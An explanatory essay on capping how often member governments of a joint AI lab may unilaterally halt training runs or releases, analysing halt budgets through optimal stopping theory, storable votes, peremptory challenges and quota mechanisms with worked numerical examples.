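# Limiting how often a member may halt a joint AI lab: veto budgets, storable votes and peremptory challenges

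## Halt rights in a joint AI lab and the idea of capping them

A joint AI lab is a laboratory that several governments fund and govern together to train advanced AI models. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the lab must then decide whether to release it. A member government that distrusts the model or its partners may want the power to stop either step without winning a vote. A *halt* is one member's decision, taken alone, to stop a training run or a release for a set time. A *halt budget*, also called a veto budget, is the fixed number of halts that a member may use in one period. Under a budget, each member can still stop the lab, but each halt it uses leaves it with fewer for the rest of the period.

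Governments have only begun to set up labs of this kind. The French presidency (Élysée) announced one, the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), on 2 December 2026 in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven European countries launched the non-profit lab, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding above €1 billion and the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

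Proposals for a joint AI lab vary, and many are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. The LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction, push for an IAEA instead* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects under that name. Some describe an institute that tests models, others a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and others a joint project to build frontier models (the most capable of their time). Halt rights matter mainly for projects that build models.

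Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an early version of such a lab. MAGIC would be the only institution permitted to train advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other training runs above a threshold, for which the paper suggests 10^24 floating-point operations. The facility would have "methods in place to abort training" if a model showed signs of dangerous capabilities. The proposal leaves open who would give the order. It contains no voting rules and no right for a single member to halt anything.

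### Who could stop the lab in Forethought's proposal

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a much more specific plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought models the project on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. The nine founding countries would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. They would contract the work out to one or more AI companies and stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

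Votes would follow equity. The US would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%, a little under 2% each on average. Another 10% would go to countries that stay in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though companies that bought in would get no vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the US could decide those alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

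The US could therefore block any major decision, since everyone else together holds only 48%. No other founder could do so alone, but four acting together could, because only five would then remain. The draft treaty in the appendix is looser than the proposal it is meant to carry out, since it requires only two-thirds of the votes and no minimum number of founders. Under that rule, if only the founders voted, the US would have 52 of 67 points, or about 78%, and could pass major decisions alone.

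The list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not pausing a training run. A finished model stays unreleased until six founders agree to deploy it, so a worried minority of four can block its release without a halt right. But a training run continues until somebody stops it, and the ordinary voting rule leaves that choice to the US. The draft treaty does require development to follow a "responsible scaling policy", approved by a supermajority, that ties rising capabilities to stronger safeguards. This policy could list conditions for a pause, but a member that saw a danger not on the list would still have only its 2% of the vote.

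The proposal does give the leadership of every founding member one strong unilateral power, which is access to kill switches in all of the project's data centres. Half of the data centres would be in the US and half in other founding countries. Forethought intends the switches to guard against defection by the US, such as seizing the data centres once AGI exists. The proposal doesn't limit how often or for how long a member may use them, and the draft treaty omits them.

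Forethought doubts that Washington would accept the switches. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, describes a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own share at any time if it thinks the others are breaking the agreement. This naturally caps each founder at one protest, and the founder loses its own chips by making it. That may be a reasonable response to a coup by the leading member, but it is far too drastic for a member that wants two weeks to examine a troubling test result.

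Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents its plan as work in progress. The plan's central bet is that other countries would have real influence over a few decisions while the US runs the project day to day. A halt right fits this arrangement only if members use it rarely.

### Two ways for a halt rule to fail

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) distinguishes two opposite failures of any stopping mechanism, non-activation and wrongful activation. In a joint lab, non-activation means that a dangerous training run or release goes ahead, and wrongful activation means that the lab loses time on safe work.

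His example of non-activation is an escalator accident near Boston. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Every rider was free to press the button, with no limit or penalty. A limit on halts is therefore only one possible reason people fail to use them, and removing a cap does not guarantee that anyone will act.

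Wrongful activation is harder to identify because the parties tend to disagree about whether a stop was wrongful. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI company, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a method of bypassing the safeguards but, as Perez notes, disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and already known. Global access returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. In a joint lab, eight other governments would also have had their own views on whether the halt was justified.

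When any member can halt a joint lab, adding members makes it less likely that a dangerous model goes unnoticed but more likely that a safe one is halted. Suppose nine members judge a model independently, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. The chance that at least one of them halts it is 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37%. If the model is dangerous and each member has only a 40% chance of noticing, the chance that all nine miss it is 0.6^9, or about 1%. Real members would share test results and advisers, so their errors would be correlated, and both effects would be weaker than these figures suggest.

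Honest mistakes are easier to handle than *pretextual halts*, which a member justifies by safety but uses for another purpose, such as slowing a rival or extracting a larger share of the computing power. If members can halt the lab without limit or penalty, one of them can repeat a fourteen-day halt until the others give in. This turns a temporary power into a permanent veto, and the lab in effect runs on unanimity. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes a known trade-off in which unanimity protects each state from exploitation by the rest and makes joining easier, but slows decisions. The overview is a rough note that relies partly on conversations with language models, but it takes this point from established work in law and economics by Posner and Sykes. It also reports Blake and Payton's finding, from about 300 organisations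 founded between 1944 and 2005, that small bodies and security bodies are the most likely to choose unanimity. A nine-member AI lab would be both, so a demand for unlimited halts would be unsurprising.

A cap limits abuse directly, since a member with two halts cannot stop the lab forever. But it also makes members more likely to fail to halt a dangerous model. A member may have used all its halts before the real danger comes, or may save its last one when a result is moderately alarming in case something worse follows. If only three of the nine members in the example above had halts left, the chance that a dangerous model would pass unchallenged would rise from 1% to about 22% (0.6^3).

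### Restraints on stopping that do not count uses

Some designers accept the unlimited veto, at least in principle. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips with built-in rules that a group of states must approve. It argues that if every approver had a veto, frontier development would need the consent of all major stakeholders, which could be seen as justified given the stakes. But it concedes that major states would probably refuse an arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would restrict AI development and does not set up a joint lab. It lets a technical body make decisions quickly, but each member of an executive council, at first the US and China, can veto them.

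Other proposals limit how long a halt can last. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a project under US control in which any worried member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once. Keeping it halted would require increasingly senior approval, starting with a written justification within the hour and, if the threat looked credible, an appeal to the board and a senior official a few hours later. The short first pause is meant to contain sabotage "under the guise of safety concern", a risk the paper acknowledges in a footnote. This works inside one government because every halt soon reaches a common superior, but nine sovereign members have no such superior.

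Intelsat is a closer precedent among states. According to Forethought, its interim rules required an important decision to have the US votes plus another 12.5%, which meant winning some European support. After sixty days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the US could reach without the Europeans. The Europeans could therefore, in effect, delay a decision for sixty days, but only if they acted as a group.

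A third method is to limit the grounds for a halt. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose giving research institutions a veto over military uses of AI work. They would tie the veto to thresholds set in advance, such as credible evidence of military integration, and add collective decision-making and an appeal procedure. Such grounds need a judge whom all sides accept and some agreement on what the evidence means. The June 2026 dispute suggests that both would be hard to get for a frontier model.

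No published design for an AI lab appears to cap the number of halts. Wider AI governance rules offer little guidance. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven; none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. A numerical cap can be enforced without judging motives or evidence, but it therefore treats justified and pretextual halts alike.

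### Where the idea of a cap comes from

Kevin Drum argued for a cap in a 2010 Mother Jones post about the US Senate. A minority of senators can hold up a bill by refusing to end debate, and the majority then needs sixty of the hundred senators to vote for cloture before it can move on. Drum suggested that the parties agree to force no more than, say, 20 of these votes each per session. He would also have limited holds, by which a single senator delays a nominee or a bill, to perhaps one per senator per session. The minority could still fight major legislation or a nominee it found truly noxious, but could no longer stall the Senate "out of pique or pure partisan rancor".

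Drum did not expect anyone to adopt the plan, and he offered no evidence for how senators would behave under it. He foresaw two side effects that would also apply to a lab. The cap would make timing strategic, as it is for football coaches deciding when to use a timeout or a challenge. It would also strengthen party leaders, because someone would have to decide which of the party's members got to use the 20. A government with two halts a year would likewise have to decide whether its safety institute, defence ministry or trade ministry got to use them.

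Capped halt rights resemble two mechanisms that have been studied more, storable votes in voting theory and peremptory challenges in law. Storable votes give each committee member a stock of votes to use across a series of yes-or-no decisions. A member can skip a decision it cares little about and cast several votes on one it cares about a great deal.

A peremptory challenge, or strike, lets a party to a trial remove a prospective juror without giving a reason. Each party has a limited number of challenges. A peremptory challenge resembles a capped halt more closely, since one party acts alone and the removal takes effect without a vote.

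### A running example

Suppose nine governments share an AI lab. Each month the lab reaches a *checkpoint*, when it decides whether to continue training or to release a model. Each member may call two halts a year, and each halt stops the training run or release for fourteen days. The number nine comes from Forethought's list of founders; the other numbers are made up for illustration.

One member can then stop the lab for at most 28 days a year, compared with 168 days if it could halt all twelve checkpoints. The cap gives less protection against a group, because six of the nine members, with two halts each, could still halt every checkpoint by taking turns. A member may also run out of halts through honest error. With the 5% rate of false alarms assumed earlier, it has about a 12% chance of using both halts on safe models before the year ends.

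## How a fixed number of halts changes the decision to use one

With unlimited halts, a member can simply stop every checkpoint that it would gain from stopping. A budget makes the decision harder because a halt used in March is no longer available in September. The member must weigh the current checkpoint against ones it has not yet seen.

A member's *stake* in a checkpoint is how much the member gains, by its own judgment, from halting it. The stake is net of the member's own losses from the halt, such as its share of the lost time, so it can be negative. The *opportunity cost* of a halt is the expected value of the future uses the member gives up by using it now. The *threshold* is the smallest stake at which using a halt now is better than keeping it.

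### Deriving the threshold

Suppose one member acts alone. It learns its stake in each checkpoint only when the checkpoint arrives, other members' halts do not affect it, and halting one checkpoint does not change its stakes in later ones. Let v be its stake in the present checkpoint, k the number of halts it has left, and t the number of checkpoints left, including this one. V(k, t) is the total stake the member can expect to collect over those t checkpoints if it uses its halts as well as possible.

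If the member halts, it collects v and goes into the remaining t−1 checkpoints with k−1 halts. If it lets the checkpoint pass, it collects nothing now and keeps all k. Before it knows v, its position is therefore worth

V(k, t) = E max[v + V(k−1, t−1), V(k, t−1)]

where E means the expected value over all the stakes that might come up. V is zero when the member has no halts or no checkpoints left. Comparing the two options shows that the member should halt when

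v > V(k, t−1) − V(k−1, t−1).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It is the value of having k halts for the rest of the year minus the value of having k−1, which is what the member gives up by halting.

Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. According to *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026), Cayley posed the first one, about drawing lottery tickets from an urn, and solved it by working backwards from the last draw. *A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem* (Derman, Lieberman and Ross, 1972) introduced the version with several uses. It assigns n workers of differing ability to n jobs that arrive one at a time. A worker of ability p earns p times the value of the job and is then unavailable. A halt budget is the special case where k workers have ability 1 and the rest have ability 0. The paper proved that the cut-offs for assigning a job depend only on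 the number of jobs left and the distribution of their values. To use its halts well, a member therefore needs to know how many checkpoints remain and how large its stakes tend to be.

### The running example, month by month

In the running example, each member has two halts for twelve monthly checkpoints. Suppose a member's stakes are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5.

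An unused halt expires at the end of December, so the threshold that month is zero. The member halts whatever comes up and gains 0.5 on average. In November, a member with one halt should therefore use it only on a stake above 0.5. Such a stake comes up half the time and averages 0.75. The other half of the time, the member waits and can expect to gain 0.5 in December. A single halt is therefore worth the average of 0.75 and 0.5, or 0.625, at the start of November, and this is the threshold for a member with one halt in October.

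A member with two halts in November can stop both remaining checkpoints and has no reason to save a halt, so its position is worth 1.0. Using one of its two halts in October would leave it with a position worth 0.625 instead, a loss of 1.0 − 0.625 = 0.375. Repeating these steps back to January gives the following thresholds.

| Checkpoint | Threshold with two halts left | Threshold with one halt left |
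|---|---|---|
| January | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| February | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| March | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| April | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| May | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| June | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| July | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| August | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| September | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| October | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| November | 0 | 0.50 |
| December | 0 | 0 |

*Storable votes* (Casella 2005) also gives the November figure of 0.50, as the intensity of preference at which a committee member should use a vote now instead of saving it for a second and final meeting.

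Because the thresholds fall over the year, the same test result can lead to different decisions in different months. At a stake of 0.75, for example, a member with both halts would let the checkpoint pass from January to March but halt it from April on. A member with one halt left would let it pass until August. Moderate dangers are therefore most likely to go unchallenged early in the period, when the most months remain in which the member might need a halt.

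More checkpoints raise the threshold for using a halt further. With a single halt and n uniform draws, the gap between the expected payoff and the maximum of 1 shrinks roughly as 2/n, as *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* notes, citing Moser. With weekly checkpoints, a member with one halt would begin the year with a threshold of about 0.96.

A member that follows the thresholds in the table collects about 1.68 over the year, or 0.84 per halt. That is most of the 1.77 it would average if it could see all twelve stakes in January and pick the two largest. If it halted the first two checkpoints regardless of their stakes, it would average 1.0.

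The budget is less reassuring as protection against the worst cases. Stakes above 0.9 exceed every threshold in the table, so the member always halts a checkpoint with such stakes if it has a halt left. But in 89% of years it has used both halts before December, and over the year it stops only about 64% of these checkpoints, because the rest arrive after its budget has run out. Perfect foresight would raise the share to 88%. Even a member that follows the best available policy and makes no errors of judgement can therefore have no halts left when a grave danger arrives.

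### Leftover halts at the end of the year

A halt under a budget resembles a financial option with an expiry date. FanGraphs' *Should Managers Save Their Challenges?* makes the same comparison for baseball managers' limited video replay challenges. As the date approaches, the value a member gives up by using a halt falls to zero, so any gain justifies using it.

When stakes are uniformly distributed, a member has an 11% chance of reaching December with a halt left and is about half as likely to halt in December as in January, so there is no year-end rush. The average stake behind a halt falls from 0.90 in January to 0.50 in December.

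The result is different if serious cases are rare. Suppose one checkpoint in ten is serious, with a stake of 1, and the other nine are minor, with a stake of 0.05. The member never uses a halt on a minor case early, because another will always be available later. It waits for serious cases until it has as many halts as there are checkpoints left, and then halts every remaining checkpoint. In the 66% of years with fewer than two serious cases, the member uses at least one halt on a minor case in November or December. If there were nine such members, with serious cases in different months, at least one would almost certainly halt the December checkpoint, whatever model was under review.

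A member will use a spare halt on a minor matter only if it gains something from the halt. If its own companies are waiting for a release, it loses by halting a safe model and will let the spare halt expire. Members that gain from delay itself, perhaps because they are behind their partners commercially, have the most reason to use up their budgets.

The calendar may also be less certain than the example assumes, because a lab can add checkpoints, cancel them or finish a training run early. Nakai (1985), in *Optimal Assignment for a Random Sequence with an Unknown Number of Jobs*, solved the assignment problem for this situation. The best policy depends on what the decision-maker has learned about the number of jobs still to come. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) also extends the threshold method to a random horizon. If a member hears a rumour in August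 that the lab will reach no further checkpoints after September, it should use the threshold it would otherwise have used in November.

### A large stake need not mean a grave danger

In the formula, v is everything the member gains from a halt, and there is no separate term for danger. The gain can come from averting harm to the member's people, delaying a competitor's product, or both, and only the total affects its decision. If a danger would fall mainly on other countries, v may be small even if the danger is severe.

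Suppose member A has one halt left at the October checkpoint. Evaluators report that the model in training gives novices somewhat more help with cyberattacks than anyone expected. A puts its stake in a halt at 0.7, which is above the October threshold of 0.63, so in an ordinary year A would use its halt.

This year, however, the lab will decide in December whether to release a model that companies in country B are waiting to sell. A considers the model safe, but a fourteen-day delay would let A's own companies sign up customers first, and A values that at 0.9. Keeping its last halt is therefore worth slightly more than 0.9, because an even bigger stake could arise in November. So A doesn't use the halt on the cyberattack problem. Unless a stake above 0.9 does arise in November, A halts the safe model in December and cites a safety concern.

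With unlimited halts, A would have stopped both. The cap eliminated the justified halt and left the pretextual one.

Strategic uses have another advantage in this competition because they are often predictable. A release appears on the lab's calendar months ahead, while an alarming test result usually comes without notice. A sure gain of 0.9 in December raises A's threshold as soon as A learns of it, but A can count a future danger only as an average over what might happen.

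A would still use a halt if it expected a checkpoint to end in catastrophe for itself, because no later use could be worth as much and v would exceed any threshold. Capped halts are more likely to fail when the evidence is ambiguous and A thinks a large harm is possible but improbable. The expected loss then looks moderate compared with a commercial gain that is certain.

### The case for quotas when nobody can check the reasons

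A quota can still help the other members learn how serious an objection is, which an inquiry into motives does not. Suppose they asked A at each checkpoint how serious its objection was. If A loses nothing by saying "very serious", it will always say so, and the answer will carry no information. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) showed that rationing can make such answers informative without payments or anyone checking the answers.

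Their simplest example has two people who choose between options a and b. Each may favour either option, strongly or weakly, and these four cases are equally likely. When the two disagree, they would like the one with the stronger preference to win. A single decision can't achieve this, because each would claim to care strongly. But suppose they face many such decisions, and each must claim a strong preference for a in exactly a quarter of them, a weak preference for a in another quarter, and likewise for b. A person who exaggerates on one decision must then understate a preference on another. Someone who uses a strong claim on a minor matter may lose on a major one, so each does best by making strong claims where the preferences really are strong.

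The general theorem covers any number of people and any finite set of choices. Each person must report each type of preference as often as it is expected to occur, and the group then takes the decision that would be right if the reports were true. The rule for choosing must be efficient, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected payoff without lowering another's. Otherwise people could gain by swapping their reports around. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that, with an efficient rule, there is an equilibrium in which everyone lies as rarely as the quota permits. They also proved that, if the mechanism includes a check against coordinated reports, the payoffs in every equilibrium approach the intended ones as the number of decisions grows, and the gain from colluding approaches zero.

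Some lying is unavoidable because a person's real preferences will not exactly match the expected frequencies. The share of forced lies is of the order of 1/√K for K decisions, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many decisions. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects the earlier result to allow each person slightly more lies than the quota forces, and at most one more when there are only two types of report.

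A halt budget is a crude quota of this kind, in which a member can report "halt" or "proceed" but can report "halt" only a limited number of times. Jackson and Sonnenschein also consider decisions spread over time, where a person who has used up one type of report cannot make it again. Their result still holds if people are patient enough. They say its closest forerunners are McAfee's work on taking turns to pick objects and a 1982 model by Townsend, in which two people share risk and one of them may claim only a limited number of bad years.

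The quota leads A to reveal how it ranks its own stakes. Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that each person's payoff depends only on that person's own preferences, but in a joint lab one member's evidence of danger matters to everybody. They note that a nearly truthful equilibrium still exists in such cases, though some problems may also have equilibria that are far from truthful. Even a perfectly truthful A would rank the December release above the October hazard.

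*Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) gives a different argument for quotas. In its model, a principal delegates a series of decisions to an agent who knows more but may have a bias unknown to the principal. In one of the paper's examples, a school lets a teacher assign grades without knowing whether the teacher is too harsh, too lenient or too fond of extremes. The school protects itself best against the worst type of teacher by fixing how many of each grade the teacher must give, because some type of teacher could exploit any looser rule.

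A quota works only if the teacher and the school would rank the students in the same order. For halts, a member and its partners must agree on which checkpoints are more dangerous, though they may disagree about how many deserve a halt. An overcautious government meets this condition, so a quota handles it well, but a government that is trying to slow a rival does not meet it.

When cases arrive one at a time, a member and its partners may disagree about when to use a halt even if they agree on which cases are more dangerous. In an example adapted from Frankel, a member must use exactly one halt over two checkpoints, each of which is equally likely to be safe, moderately dangerous or very dangerous. Everyone agrees on that order, but the partners consider a moderate danger nearly as acceptable as none, while the member considers it nearly as bad as a severe one. If the first checkpoint is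 moderately dangerous, the partners want to save the halt and the member wants to use it. With Frankel's payoffs, each side expects about 12.3 from its preferred choice and 6.3 from the other. They would have agreed if they had seen both checkpoints before deciding.

If the partners do know the direction of the bias, a plain cap is easier to defend. In *Delegating Multiple Decisions*, Frankel (2016) found that capping an agent against its known bias comes close to the ideal result when there are many independent decisions. A member known to be somewhat too quick to halt would fit this case.

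These results assume that whoever sets the quota will honour it. Lipnowski and Ramos (2018) dropped that assumption in *Repeated Delegation*. In their model, a principal relies on an agent to judge a stream of projects, and the agent would like to fund all of them. In each period the principal can delegate the choice or freeze it. The agent holds back now because the principal will tolerate some bad projects later. Lipnowski and Ramos call this arrangement a Dynamic Capital Budget. Because the principal cannot commit to rewarding the agent forever, the agent inevitably loses autonomy over time.

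Their argument suggests that allowing weak halts in December has a benefit, because members hold back in January partly in the expectation that they can use a leftover halt later. If the partners cancelled all unused halts each October, members would foresee it and make their weak halts in September instead.

### Few decisions, unknown frequencies and clusters

The attractive results for quotas depend on many independent decisions and on known frequencies. A joint lab is unlikely to have either.

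A simple model shows roughly how large the problem is. Suppose a member gains a great deal by halting a dangerous checkpoint and a little by halting a safe one. It has two halts for twelve checkpoints. It saves the halts for dangerous checkpoints as long as it can and uses any left at the end of the year. The table gives the results under different assumptions about danger.

| How often checkpoints are dangerous | Dangerous checkpoints per year | Share the member cannot halt | Halts per year spent on safe checkpoints |
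|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6, independently | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 12, independently | 1 | 9% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 3, independently | 4 | 52% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 6, in runs of four months | 2 | 58% | 1.2 |

In the top row, the quota equals the expected number of dangerous checkpoints, which is two a year. A quarter of the dangerous checkpoints still go ahead, because some years have three or more and the member can halt only two. With 200 halts for 1,200 checkpoints, the share would be about 3%, as the square-root rule predicts, but 1,200 checkpoints at one a month would take a century.

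The next two rows show what happens if the designers misjudge the frequency. If danger is half as common as they thought, more than one halt a year goes to a safe model. If it is twice as common, about half of all dangerous checkpoints proceed. More decisions would not help. With 200 halts for 1,200 checkpoints and danger at one in three, the member still could not stop half of the dangerous ones. Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism takes the frequencies as given, but nobody has a track record for estimating how often frontier training runs become dangerous. The rate may well change as models become more capable, so last year's experience would be a poor guide to next year's quota.

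In the bottom row, dangers have the right average frequency but cluster together. The lab does three training runs of four months each, and a run is either sound throughout or flawed at all four checkpoints. Most years then contain no danger, and both halts go to waste. In other years the member spends both on the first two checkpoints of a flawed run and cannot halt it at the last two. This is too pessimistic if a halt leads the lab to find and fix the flaw, because one halt may then be enough for the whole run. But fourteen days may be too short for that, and the partners may not accept that there is a flaw.

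Clustering also causes problems in theoretical models. *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2015) studied an agent whose need for a good switches between high and low over time, and found that efficiency falls as each state becomes more persistent. Casella concedes that assuming independence between votes is not ideal even for her own example, a central bank council voting monthly on interest rates.

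The only remedy left to a member that runs out of halts in a bad year is to leave the lab, which no budget can prevent. Jackson and Sonnenschein discuss a similar case, a seller in 500 linked sales who happens to value nearly everything too highly to profit from the arrangement. Their theorem still holds if participants may withdraw from the whole scheme after seeing its results. It can fail if they may opt out of individual decisions, because some would then lie and selectively withdraw. Ad hoc exemptions from a halt budget could create the same problem.

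The number of halts could instead adjust to the member's behavior. Guo and Hörner point out that a fixed budget reveals nothing about how many cases are serious. One of their motivating examples is a hospital where patients value a nurse's time whether or not they are in danger, and where nurses who answer every alarm are soon overwhelmed. The best rule in their model entitles the agent to claim some number of units in a row, "no questions asked". Each claim reduces that number, and holding back can increase it. As the agent becomes more patient, the loss under this rule shrinks much faster than under a fixed quota.

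The gain can be substantial. Guo and Hörner cite numerical work by Hauser and Hopenhayn on people who exchange favours, where the simplest budget rules can lose up to 30% of the available surplus. But the adjustable entitlement is probably unsuitable for a joint lab, because in the long run the agent always ends up receiving the good either in every period or never again. Applied to halts, this would eventually leave some governments with a permanent veto and others with no right to halt.

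## Storable votes: letting members concentrate votes on the decisions they care about most

A halt budget lets one member stop the lab, and the others cannot overrule it. Storable votes also ration influence, but the side with more votes wins each decision. A member can put several of its votes on a decision it cares about, and the others can defeat it by putting more votes on the opposing side.

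Casella proposed storable votes with the European Union in mind. Majority voting is fast, but it lets a majority that hardly cares override a country with a great deal at stake. She wanted a country to have more weight when a fundamental interest is under threat, in exchange for less influence over later decisions. Her central bank example is the Governing Council of the European Central Bank.

Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) knew of no institution that had used pure storable votes when they tested the idea in *An experimental study of storable votes*. The evidence for storable votes therefore comes from theory, laboratory experiments and surveys. The most similar system is cumulative voting, in which each voter distributes a fixed number of votes among the candidates in a single election. Illinois used it to elect its lower house until 1980, and many companies use it to elect their boards.

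### Two voters and two meetings

In Casella's simplest model, two voters meet twice, and each time they either adopt a change or keep the status quo. A change is worth v to a voter, where v lies between −1 and 1, and the status quo is worth 0. Each voter learns its v only at the meeting, and the values are independent. A voter receives one vote per meeting and may save the first vote for the second meeting. A coin toss settles ties between voters who disagree.

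Using the vote at the first meeting raises a voter's chance of getting its way by 25 percentage points, whatever the other voter does. The chance rises from 75% to 100% if the other voter saves its vote, and from 50% to 75% if the other voter uses it. The chance is never below 50% because the two voters agree half the time. The vote is therefore worth v/4 to a voter who favours the change.

At the second meeting both voters use all their remaining votes. Let W be a voter's expected payoff from a meeting at which both have equal votes. A voter with two votes against one always gets its way and expects 2W. A voter with one against two has no influence and expects zero, because good and bad outcomes cancel out. Using the first vote lowers a voter's expected payoff at the second meeting from 2W to W or from W to 0. The loss is W in either case, or δW if the voter discounts the future by a factor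 δ.

A voter should therefore vote at the first meeting when v/4 exceeds δW, which means v > 4δW. The same threshold applies to the strength of opposition when v is negative. If all values of v are equally likely and the voters don't discount the future, W is 1/8 and the threshold is 1/2, which is the average strength of preference.

Over the two meetings each voter then expects 0.281, which is 12.5% more than the 0.25 expected under ordinary voting. The gain comes from the first meeting, where a voter gets its way 87.5% of the time when it cares a lot and 62.5% when it cares little. Under ordinary voting the figure is 75% in both cases. If the side that cared more always won, each voter would expect 0.333, so storable votes achieve a little over a third of the possible improvement.

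Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 produces a gain if both voters use it, so they don't need to find the exact one. Without discounting, a voter who uses such a threshold gains regardless of the other's threshold. Casella also proved that, with two voters and more than one meeting, storable votes beat ordinary voting for any continuous distribution of preferences, and that the relative gain grows with the number of meetings.

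Her voters receive their votes gradually and cannot borrow against future ones. One reason she gives is that governments and officials change, and borrowing would let current members use up their successors' influence. A halt budget issued in full every January has the same problem, since a government facing a June election could use all its halts and leave its successor none until the new year.

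### Why a small committee can lose

The results are less clear with more than two voters. In the two-meeting model with uniform preferences, Casella found gains for every committee size except three and five. Even-numbered committees gain most when they are small, mainly because ordinary voting often leaves them tied. Ordinary voting already works fairly well in odd-numbered committees, which leaves less room for improvement.

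When two voters disagree, it is efficient for the one who cares more to win. In a committee of three, a lone dissenter should win only if it cares more than the other two combined. Casting many votes is an imperfect sign that a member cares that much. At the last meeting it is no sign at all, because members have no reason to save votes and will use all they have left even if they hardly care.

Suppose two of the three members vote at the first meeting and the third saves its vote. The third member then has two votes at the second meeting, and the others have one each. If the other two both oppose the third member, the vote is tied, and the third member wins half the time on a matter that may mean little to it. In this situation, the average payoff from the last meeting is five-sixths of what ordinary voting would give. If each member were equally likely to vote or save at the first meeting,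 this situation would arise three times in eight.

A longer series of meetings reduces the problem because the last one matters less. In Casella's simulations with three voters, storable votes performed worst relative to ordinary voting when there were three meetings, and improved as more were added. They also did better when preferences were less polarised, with many mild opinions and few strong ones. A voter who feels strongly about nearly everything has few unimportant decisions on which to save votes. With uniformly distributed preferences, storable votes still did worse than ordinary voting for three voters, even in the longest series she simulated.

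A nine-member lab should not expect a large efficiency gain from storable votes. Casella's model predicts a gain for nine members over two meetings, but the result depends on the details of the rule. The version in the 2006 experiment gives each member one regular vote per decision plus a stock of bonus votes. With seven members and three decisions, the predicted share of the possible surplus is 86.3% under this version and 88.6% under ordinary voting.

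Letting members trade votes would not solve the problem. Casella compared storable votes with a system in which members exchange a vote now for a vote later. With two members and two meetings, both systems give the same results. With three members, the buyer controls the first meeting and the seller controls the second, so the third member has no say in either. Tradable votes did worse in every case she tried.

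### What happened in the laboratory

Working out the best number of votes to cast is difficult. A member must estimate how likely one more vote is to change the result now and how likely it is to change a later one, and both depend on how many votes the other members have left. Casella and colleagues therefore tested whether people could use storable votes well enough to benefit from them.

In 13 main sessions, 182 students at Caltech and UCLA voted in groups of two, three or six on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one regular vote per proposal and as many bonus votes as there were proposals. A computer gave each student a random value between −100 and 100 for each proposal, and students earned money whenever a vote went their way. After each series they joined new groups and started again, usually for 30 rounds.

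The researchers scored results from 0 to 100, where 0 meant deciding at random whenever a group was not unanimous and 100 meant always choosing the side with the larger total value.

| Group size | Ordinary voting, predicted | Storable votes, two proposals, predicted | Storable votes, three proposals, predicted | Average gain over ordinary voting, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 37 | 52.6 | 38 |
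| 3 | 85.7 | 80.4 to 85.7 | 80.7 | −3 |
| 6 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 4 |

The observed payoffs were very close to those the theory predicted. Across the sessions, predicted efficiency explained 97.5% of the variation in actual efficiency. The small loss the theory predicted for groups of three also appeared.

The students did not follow the equilibrium strategy, however. With two voters and two proposals, that strategy is to cast no bonus votes on the first proposal if its value is below 50, and both if it is above. Most students split their votes. The median student cast one bonus vote once the value reached about 37, and both once it reached about 60 to 70. These cut-offs hardly changed with the size of the group, although the best strategy did, so the students seem to have followed a rule of thumb.

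Nearly all the students did use a roughly *monotone* strategy, meaning that they cast at least as many votes on a higher-value proposal as on a lower-value one. In every two-proposal session, more than half of the students would have been perfectly monotone if they had changed fewer than 10% of their decisions. Simulated students who voted at random earned less in every treatment, so the close match with theory cannot be explained simply by strategy not mattering.

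A member with halts also loses little by using an imprecise threshold. In the running example, a member with two halts collects a total stake of about 1.68 over the year under the best policy. It would collect about 1.62 with a fixed threshold of 0.7 every month, and about 1.5 with a fixed threshold of 0.5 or 0.8.

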